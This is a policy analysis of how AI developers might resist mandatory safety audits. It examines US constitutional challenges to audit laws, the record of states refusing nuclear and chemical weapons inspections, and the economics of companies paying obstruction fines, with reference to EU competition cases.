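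The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) is more favourable to regulators. Oregon makes drug companies report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases, and lets officials publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, and Oregon had published none. The court rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would be a taking. According to *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a newsletter article on the ruling, the court considered the companies' reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action.

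PhRMA, the industry group behind the case, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. It warned in its petition (PhRMA, 2026) that Oregon could destroy a secret's value by publishing it. One question in the petition, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation that their secrets are protected. If they can't, closer regulation of AI would weaken developers' claims to secrecy as well as their objections to searches.

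In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether the Court should hear the drug-pricing case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer 2026) notes that the case could affect compulsory disclosure in other regulated sectors. A ruling for the drug makers would threaten laws that make trade secrets public more than laws that require companies to show them to a confidential auditor.

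### Showing records and publishing opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel political or ideological statements, and few laws survive it. Courts are more lenient towards commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law regulating such speech must advance a substantial public interest without demanding more than necessary.

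Two Ninth Circuit rulings in 2024 gave developers useful precedents. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a duty to report how online services might harm children. The court applied strict scrutiny to both reporting duties, even though the reports went to the state.

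A developer could argue that writing a framework for catastrophic risk is much the same, because it has to predict harm on a subject politicians disagree about and then explain what it will do. A state would reply that the framework describes the developer's own product and conduct. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in the Oregon case, explaining that its 2024 rulings were based on the fact that the laws forced companies to give opinions on controversial public issues.

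The Oregon ruling also distinguished reports to the government from statements that a company must make directly to the public. The judges thought that reports to the government should not automatically face strict scrutiny, and gave tax returns and accident reports as examples of routine reporting. They did not settle the question, because they concluded that Oregon's law would survive intermediate scrutiny anyway. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point because he thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy called for strict scrutiny.

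A requirement to give an auditor training logs is easier to defend than a requirement to produce any of these reports. The logs already exist, the developer doesn't have to write an opinion, and the public may never see the logs. Requiring interviews is also fairly safe if the auditor asks what happened in training, but it would be more vulnerable if engineers had to predict whether AI will harm society.

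Requiring a developer to publish the auditor's verdict is riskier. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down part of a rule that made companies state on their websites when their products had "not been found" free of minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. A developer could similarly object to publishing an auditor's statement that it had failed to follow its own framework. The government can avoid this problem by publishing the statement itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court suggested that a state could publish fundraisers' financial reports instead of making them read the figures to donors.

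### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The law that xAI challenged, AB 2013, requires developers to post summaries of their training data on their websites. It doesn't require an audit, but the case is an early test of how these doctrines apply to AI. In its motion, xAI claimed that the law violated its rights to due process, free speech and property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest but thought the lawsuit worth following as a preview of constitutional arguments.

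On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. PPC Land reported that he found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract, because the company described how AI developers in general use data without showing what was special about its own. xAI also objected that the law didn't define "dataset", but the judge noted that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint.

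The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. In a passage quoted by MLex (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. He left open whether California could achieve its aim with a less demanding law.

On 18 November, appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amicus Brief* supports relaxed scrutiny for laws that require accurate information about commercial products. But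 PhRMA complains in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) that governments already use the Oregon ruling to justify disclosure of sensitive information in emerging industries.

Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI posted their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance would reveal its secrets. Developers may react differently to an auditor who asks for the training logs, which reveal far more than a summary.

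Judge Bernal's reasoning doesn't easily extend to models that a developer uses only internally. Customers don't choose between these models, so a state would struggle to defend compulsory public disclosures about them as commercial speech. It would have to rely on the distinction the Ninth Circuit favoured but did not adopt, under which a factual report to the government would not automatically face strict scrutiny, so a confidential audit would again be legally safer than publication.

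### How much power a private auditor can hold

Congress can't give its powers to an unsupervised private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission decided whether to approve them.

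In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court considered a challenge to the structure of a modern audit regulator, brought by an accounting firm that the PCAOB was investigating. Both sides accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although Congress had created it as a private corporation. The SEC could remove board members only for serious misconduct, and the president could not freely remove the SEC's commissioners either. The Court ruled that these two layers of protection from removal left the president with too little control. But it struck down only the board members' protection, and the PCAOB continued its inspections.

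The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has fared less well in court. Congress put this private body in charge of national rules for thoroughbred racing in 2020, under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to change them, and the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the revised law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the Authority's rulemaking role but struck down its enforcement powers, which included issuing subpoenas, searching premises and imposing penalties.

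The Supreme Court's ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) helps supporters of private auditors. The Federal Communications Commission uses a private company to help run a fund for phone and internet services, including calculating how much money the fund needs. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company advises the commission, which makes the final decision. Days later, the Court set aside the appeals courts' horseracing rulings and told those courts to reconsider in light of its decision. It did not say whether the Authority's own enforcement powers were constitutional.

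Courts are likely to accept an AI auditor that only examines evidence and writes a report. They are less likely to accept one that can also write binding standards, fine a developer or stop a release without an official's approval. The auditor's independence also matters, because the Court in *Carter Coal* objected to giving businesses power over competitors. An auditor owned by a rival developer would raise the same concern.

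Courts, rather than agencies, should also impose any large fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. An attorney general who sues in an ordinary court can avoid a dispute about whether that rule extends to audit violations.

### What a durable audit law would contain

The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act have different weaknesses under these precedents.

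| Feature of a durable law | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A judge can review a demand before penalties build up | No special procedure, but no penalty named for denying access | No clear pause in penalties of up to $1 million a day |
| Access is a condition of a licence to release models | No | No |
| The law protects secrets after the auditor has seen them | Yes, through security protocols and redactions | Yes, through narrowly tailored security protocols |
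| The auditor reports to officials, who publish the findings | No, the developer publishes a redacted copy | Partly, since an IVO reports directly to the Commerce Department |
| The auditor remains subordinate to officials and courts | Yes, the attorney general has to sue | Yes, the department licenses IVOs and an attorney general has to sue |
| Audits continue if a court strikes down another part of the law | Probably, because Illinois law generally preserves the valid parts | Uncertain, because the bill has no clause on this |

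The daily penalty is the FRONTIER Act's greatest weakness. A developer could challenge an excessive demand in court, but it might owe millions by the time the judge ruled. *Patel* requires an opportunity for review before a penalty, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that a law can't use enormous fines to scare companies out of going to court. Congress could fix the bill by giving a developer three days to object and a judge ten days to decide. Penalties would pause during that time, and the developer would have to preserve the disputed material.

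If Illinois ever adds a penalty for denying access, it should add a hearing as well.

Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws if a court strikes down the federal audit duty. Courts normally try to remove only the unconstitutional part of a statute, so the FRONTIER Act's ban on state audit laws might survive even if the federal duty did not. Developers would then face neither federal nor state audit requirements. Congress could prevent this with a clause that ends the ban whenever a court blocks the federal duty.

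A developer could also challenge an Illinois audit requirement, though not a federal one, for interfering with interstate commerce, because the auditor would mostly examine work done in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. That ruling helps Illinois, but the pork law applied to meat sold in California, while an audit covers a developer's internal conduct as well as its products.

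### A lawsuit three weeks before the release

Suppose the developer in the test case sues when the auditor makes its three requests. If the law contains a hearing procedure like the one proposed here, a judge rules by the thirteenth day. The auditor could then have the logs about a week before the release, unless an appeals court intervenes.

Without a deadline, the case could take much longer. xAI asked for California's law to be suspended on 16 January 2026 and received an answer 47 days later, on 4 March. The law remained in force meanwhile, so a developer that did the same would not gain a right to refuse. But it could release the model in the third week and risk a penalty later.

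The developer's constitutional case is weakest against the request for logs or for a saved version of the model without refusal training, because these already exist and an auditor can keep them confidential. If the developer had to build such a version, it could argue that the government can't make its programmers write code. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so the court never decided the point.

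A judge could order the developer to make its engineers available for interviews about what happened in training. An engineer could still invoke her own right to stay silent if the auditor counted as part of the government.

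## Have treaty inspections survived a refusal?

North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Russia have all blocked inspections that they had a legal duty to accept. In most of these cases, the country was still legally bound to admit inspectors after it refused, but they lost access anyway. Only Iraq later gave inspectors broad access again, and it did so while American forces were preparing to invade. An American judge can order an AI developer to open its files, but no judge can make a country admit foreign inspectors. Supporters of an AI treaty nevertheless expect a government's promise to give inspectors a standing that lasts even if the government changes its mind.

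### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. Members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of the IAEA's inspections. North Korea put off negotiating its agreement, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, and it took effect only in 1992. North Korea then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium.

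The inspectors took samples, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that they pointed to plutonium North Korea hadn't declared. The agency asked for more information and for access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, but North Korea refused to open them. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general requested a special inspection, which the agency can use when the information it has isn't enough to do its job. The board of governors, which represents the member states, called the access essential and urgent, according to a later IAEA report.

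North Korea answered on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT to defend its "supreme interests", according to a United Nations document. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The UN Security Council (1993) stressed the importance of IAEA safeguards and asked North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, one day before its three months' notice ran out, North Korea suspended the withdrawal.

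The suspension preserved the inspectors' legal right to inspect. The IAEA told its member states in 1994 that the safeguards agreement "remained fully operative". But by December 1993 the agency had not inspected any sites in North Korea for about three months. According to the United Nations, a North Korean minister had told the agency in September that it must not "unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only", and had called the dispute political. The agency replied that progress in North Korea's talks with another country could not determine what the agency inspected.

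In the spring of 1994 North Korea destroyed some of the most useful evidence of whether it had secretly removed reactor fuel to extract plutonium. It unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select and measure particular rods. The measurements would have shown how long each rod had been in the reactor, and therefore whether North Korea had removed earlier fuel. Once workers had mixed up the rods, no later inspection could recover that history.

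A new bargain brought inspectors back. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors from an American-led group. IAEA staff stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze. But the deal let North Korea postpone full compliance with the safeguards agreement until construction of the reactors was well advanced, and the special inspection never took place.

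The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. Ten days later it announced it was leaving the NPT at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments reject that reasoning, and the treaty's members have never formally settled North Korea's status.

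RFE/RL quoted an IAEA spokeswoman as warning, "Defiance is not going to work." The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council took no action over the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another freeze, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

### Iraq

Iraq had also joined the NPT, but before the 1991 Gulf War it hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA, whose inspectors mainly checked the material that Iraq declared. After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council imposed much broader inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. A new UN commission would find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. Iraq could not end the inspections by giving notice, and sanctions on its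 oil exports would continue until it complied.

Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors chased trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September a team found documents about the weapons programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents.

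The inspectors also collected evidence from sources outside Iraq's control. Trade records showed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. When the inspectors confronted it with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. A month later the official who had overseen its weapons programmes defected, and Iraq handed over a large store of documents before he could reveal what they contained.

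Iraq stopped working with the UN commission at the end of October 1998, then gave way two weeks later when American bombers were already in the air. In December the chief inspector reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams, and he withdrew them hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The strikes were meant to enforce the inspections, but Iraq responded by refusing to let the inspectors return for almost four years.

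The Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" in November 2002, and inspectors returned later that month. A new commission carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his agency had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors asked for more time, but the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

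American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles soon after the Gulf War. Some governments had taken its years of refusal as a sign that it still had something to hide, which was a reasonable inference after so much deception but wrong about the weapons. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, told his American interrogator that he had feared looking weak to Iran if inspectors showed that the weapons were gone.

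The Iraqi inspections are the best evidence that outsiders can examine a hostile state. But they depended on Iraq's defeat in a war, a unanimous Security Council resolution in 2002 and a credible threat of invasion, and few other inspectors will have such support.

### Iran

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974 and covers the nuclear sites and material Iran declares. An Additional Protocol would give the IAEA wider access, including to places Iran hasn't declared as nuclear sites. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, so it could stop applying the Protocol without formally leaving a treaty.

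Iran restricted inspections in February 2021, three years after the United States abandoned a 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency's inspectors could no longer visit undeclared locations or the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also stopped sending early designs of new nuclear facilities, though the agency considers sending them a legal duty that Iran can't drop on its own.

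Iran later barred several experienced inspectors by withdrawing its approval of them. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking it to reverse this in June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). Other inspectors were still visiting the declared enrichment plants, so they could keep track of the uranium there. When their visits stopped in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and it had verified all but eight kilograms of that. Uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

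On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

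Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 how inspections would resume. Later that month UN sanctions returned through a "snapback" mechanism, as Iran International reported. The 2015 deal let any remaining participant start a 30-day countdown, after which the old sanctions came back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Russia and China, which have vetoes, disputed that the sanctions had validly returned.

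The sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). But on 20 November the board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, inspectors saw only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that they visited it in June and again in September.

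The IAEA can no longer provide any information about the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. It doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is, because the attacks began before inspectors could first visit it. Commercial satellite images show vehicles near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency has said it believes that more than 200 kilograms of the most highly enriched uranium remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

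Iran's main argument is about safety. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that Iran "will not accept being bombed on the one hand" while handing over details of nuclear sites on the other, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He accused the agency of "deadly silence" about the attacks. The accusation is unfair to Grossi, who has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but the board has not condemned the strikes.

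The danger explains why inspectors can't simply walk into a damaged enrichment plant, but it doesn't explain as well why Iran hasn't reported what happened to the uranium, or why it has closed ten facilities that the 2025 attacks left undamaged. Iran might reply that a detailed report would help its enemies choose their next targets. By late November, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*, Iran's nuclear chief had said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked or threatened sites unless it condemned the attacks.

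The board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. A statement published by the UK government (2026) noted that the IAEA's founding statute obliges the board to report non-compliance, yet the board had waited almost 15 months after its finding to do so. When the Council took up the case in October, Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

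The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Under such an agreement, inspectors would return on terms the government had negotiated, as they did in North Korea.

Iran could also end its treaty duty to accept inspections by leaving the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* describes a fast-track bill to do so, whose supporters argue that membership has not protected Iran from attack. Parliament was still debating an exit in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In remarks carried by ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026), Grossi told reporters that leaving would not be wise. If Iran gave three months' notice and left, its safeguards agreement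 would end too. The restored Security Council resolutions would still require it to cooperate, because they don't depend on its membership of the NPT.

### The challenge inspections nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have the strongest inspection right of any arms control treaty. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The treaty organisation's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, so no single country can block an inspection.

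The inspected state then has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to provide access within the site. It may use managed access, such as covering equipment, to protect unrelated secrets. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions why they chose one of the targets. Russia could not have vetoed the inspection, though Syria might have refused to let the team reach the sites.

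Members used other methods in Syria. The organisation sent fact-finding missions that Syria agreed to admit, and later set up a team to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Syria refused to let that team in. The team interviewed witnesses elsewhere, examined samples and munition fragments, and concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. The following year the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

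The lack of requests might mean that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating, or that governments are afraid to request one. A government that makes a request may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state can also request an inspection in return. Either explanation fits the 29 years without a request, so that record can't show which is right. Some AI treaty drafts let inspectors demand access to suspicious sites. No state has had to decide whether to obey a request for a challenge inspection, so the right to make one isn't proof that such demands work.

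### New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between Russia and the United States, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two governments discussed disputes in a joint commission, and no international agency was involved.

Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused. It said sanctions and travel restrictions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from travelling, and in January 2023 it declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

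Russia suspended its participation the next month. The treaty let either side withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. The objection had no practical effect because no court or council could rule on it. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, which punished Russia but also gave up any remaining exchange of information.

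Both governments could still use satellites to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not to see how many warheads a missile carried, which inspectors used to check at the bases. In early 2025 American officials judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for most of the previous year and might at times have slightly exceeded it. They could not be more precise without inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so the treaty and the legal right to inspect expired in February 2026.

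### What decided whether inspectors returned

| Case | Could the state lawfully leave? | Who could respond to a refusal? | Time from refusal to formal finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Yes, on three months' notice | The Security Council, subject to vetoes | Less than two months |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | The Security Council, and states willing to use force | Often days |
| Iran, since 2021 | Yes, on three months' notice | The Security Council, subject to vetoes | About six years for the undeclared sites |
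| Russia under New START | Yes, on three months' notice | Only the United States | About six months |

An exit clause weakens a treaty even if the state never completes its withdrawal. North Korea used its notice period as a bargaining tool, then claimed ten years later that the days that had already passed still counted. A better clause would restart the notice period whenever a state suspends its withdrawal. It could also require a departing state to keep inspectors' seals and cameras in place until the inspectors have made a final count.

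An enforcement body is of little use if the offender's allies can block it. The snapback of Iranian sanctions and the vote on challenge inspections both address this by letting enforcement proceed unless objectors have enough votes to stop it. This design is useful for any treaty among rival powers. But snapback only punished Iran, which still decides whether inspectors can enter. It also worked only because Iran had accepted it in 2015, when it wanted relief from sanctions.

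A quick finding of non-compliance did not restore access either. In 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea non-compliant within two months, but North Korea still allowed no special inspection. Speed matters more for protecting evidence. Inspectors could have measured the fuel at Yongbyon if they had arrived before North Korea unloaded the reactor. In Iran, the dispute over undeclared sites lasted six years before the board reached a finding, and the war began the next day.

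The IAEA doesn't have to prove that a state is building a bomb, an advantage that AI auditors could copy. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the agency's board can act when the agency is "not able to verify" that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, and the board made the same finding about North Korea in 1993. Such a finding resembles a financial auditor's disclaimer, except that it can lead to sanctions. A state therefore can't avoid a formal finding by hiding evidence, though it may still avoid punishment.

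Inspectors learned the most from outside evidence. Samples exposed the gap in North Korea's declaration, and trade records forced Iraq to admit its biological programme. In both cases, the inspectors had already gained enough access to know what to look for. The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's uranium is less secure because it can be moved. The agency's figure for June 2025 is precise, but it becomes less useful with each month without an inspection.

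### Where the comparison with a company fails

When a country refuses inspectors, no higher government can make it admit them. Other countries can offer a deal, restrict its trade or attack it, but in Iraq and Iran the attacks drove the inspectors out. If a company refuses, its government can enforce access through the courts. The company can't exempt itself from a statute by giving three months' notice, as a country can when it withdraws from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it moved abroad, it would have to take its staff and computers with it or leave them within reach of the courts.

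These histories are therefore poor evidence that a company could resist its own government's inspectors for years, but better evidence of what happens when a government protects a developer from foreign ones. If the White House backed an American developer's refusal, inspectors sent under a treaty would be in much the same position as the IAEA in Iran, with a legal right to inspect but no access. The United States could also veto UN Security Council sanctions itself, whereas Iran and North Korea would need an ally to do so.

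Evidence would be easier to destroy before an AI inspection than before a nuclear one. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves traces that a laboratory can detect years later, whereas a developer can delete a training log in seconds, and no satellite can show what the log contained. An AI treaty would need to make developers preserve copies of their logs before any dispute began, preferably somewhere their own government couldn't erase them.

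Treaty procedures could also be too slow for the three-week deadline in the test case. If the auditor's requests took as long to lead to a formal finding as the IAEA's did in 1993, the finding would come 30 days after the model's release. A challenge inspection could be much faster, taking eight and a half days with the minimum notice, the longest permitted delay before access and a full inspection. But that is possible only if the host government meets the deadlines, and no government has yet had to do so.

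## Does refusing cost more than complying?

A company that can't withdraw from a law may still decide that the penalty for breaking it is worth paying. A simple model compares what a developer gains by refusing an audit with what it expects to lose. The developer refuses if

G > p × S + B

G is the gain from refusing, which includes avoiding delay, demands on staff time, exposure of secrets and the consequences of anything the auditor would have found. S is the size of the sanction, and p is the chance that the developer will have to pay it after any appeal. B is the business the developer expects to lose, either because an authority or a large customer stops its sales or because customers and investors suspect it is hiding serious problems.

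Suppose refusing is worth $100 million to a developer, and it sees a 10% chance of a $500 million fine. The expected fine is $50 million, so the developer refuses unless it also expects refusing to lose it more than $50 million of business.

### The penalties for a company with $65 billion in revenue

The table applies the legal maximum to an imaginary developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute.

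| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.005% | 24 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one refusal lasting three weeks | $21 million | 0.03% | Less than 3 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, one refusal lasting a year | $365 million | 0.6% | 2 days |
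| EU AI Act | $1.95 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The Illinois General Assembly made the penalty depend on how severe the violation is, so a first refusal might cost even less than eight minutes of revenue.

Now suppose cooperating with the audit would delay a new model by three weeks. Assume the model would raise the company's revenue by 20%, or $13 billion a year, from the day of its release, and half of the extra revenue would be profit. The delay would then cost about $750 million in sales and $375 million in profit. Both assumptions are guesses. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the model three weeks later, and larger if they signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

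If the developer expects to lose no business by refusing, the Illinois penalty can't outweigh a gain of $375 million, even if the developer is certain to pay it. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would have to run for more than a year to outweigh that gain. The maximum European fine would deter the developer only if the developer expected at least a one in five chance of paying it. Even if the new model raised revenue by only 5%, it would add about $94 million in profit over three weeks, more than four times the FRONTIER Act penalty for that period.

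But complying causes this delay only if the release has to wait for the auditor. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires that, so a developer could cooperate and still release on time. It would then refuse mainly to protect secrets or avoid an awkward finding. Under a rule like the FDA's, refusing would delay the release, and each day of refusal would cost the imaginary developer about $18 million in profit, 18 times the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty.

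Suspicion could also cost the developer more than any American penalty. If customers who provide 2% of its revenue left, it would lose $1.3 billion a year in sales. But those customers would first have to find out about the refusal. The bill in the US House of Representatives would help by requiring the largest developers to publish each assessment report, with redactions, within 30 days. The report would mention the refusal, but a customer might read it only after the release.

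The model treats a developer as a single decision-maker that cares only about money, so it probably overstates the likelihood of refusal. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors breach their duty to a company if they knowingly make it break the law, even if the violation is profitable. A board that recorded a decision to pay the fine and withhold the logs would risk a shareholder lawsuit. The company's lawyers are more likely to argue that the law doesn't require it to hand over the logs.

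### What obstruction has cost in EU competition cases

The best-documented cases of companies fined for obstructing officials come from European competition law. In May 2006, European Commission inspectors searched the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, part of a German energy group. They needed more than a day, so they locked documents in a room and sealed the door. When they returned the next day, the seal showed signs of tampering, according to City AM's *E.ON loses its appeal against €38m EU seal tampering fine*.

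The Commission fined E.ON Energie €38 million on 30 January 2008, 20 months after the inspection. The company's first appeal failed in December 2010, when the General Court agreed that it had at least been negligent, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON fine for breaking seal upheld* (2010). Its second appeal failed in November 2012, six and a half years after the inspection, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012). EUbusiness reported that the fine was about 0.14% of the company's annual turnover, although the law allows up to 1%. It is still the largest fine for obstructing a surprise inspection, according to *Gone but not forgotten*, a briefing on a later case by the law firm Macfarlanes.

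That case concerned International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company that makes ingredients for perfume and food. In March 2023 a senior employee in France learned that he was a target of an inspection and deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024) says that the inspectors noticed the deletion and recovered most, and possibly all, of the relevant messages. IFF immediately admitted what had happened and helped the inspectors.

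The European Commission considered 0.3% of turnover an appropriate fine for International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which had deleted WhatsApp messages, but halved it to €15.9 million because the company cooperated. The Commission took more than 15 months to impose the fine, even though IFF accepted liability. *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages* describes this as the Commission's first fine for deleting messages from a chat app.

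Other fines have also been far below the ceiling. The energy company EPH paid €2.5 million, or 0.25% of its turnover, for failing to keep an email account blocked and for diverting emails during an inspection, according to Clifford Chance's *€15.9 million for deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024). Noerr's *Dawn raid update* reports fines of 0.065% to 0.25% in three cases before IFF. Fines for incomplete answers to written questions can be even smaller. A&L Goodbody (2025) reports one of around €172,000.

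E.ON Energie and IFF each paid about a seventh of the maximum fine. If the Commission fined the imaginary developer the same proportion of the AI Act's higher ceiling, it would pay between $270 million and $295 million. The developer would earn $375 million by releasing the model three weeks earlier, so even a certain fine of that size would not deter it. Without IFF's discount for cooperation, the equivalent fine would be $585 million, which would deter the developer only if it thought the chance of paying was at least about two in three. However, the Commission need not follow its competition practice in AI cases and could impose a much higher fine.

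A company can benefit from obstructing an investigation, even when the fine is high, if doing so hides a worse violation. Redondo, writing on a King's College London blog, explains that this is why the Court of Justice wanted obstruction fines to deter. A company can be fined up to 10% of its turnover for breaking competition law but only up to 1% for breaking the seal that protects the evidence. The AI Act narrows the gap by setting the same 3% ceiling for breaking its rules and for withholding a model. But a developer that knows it has broken the rules still doesn't risk a larger fine by refusing access, and the Commission might never prove the original violation.

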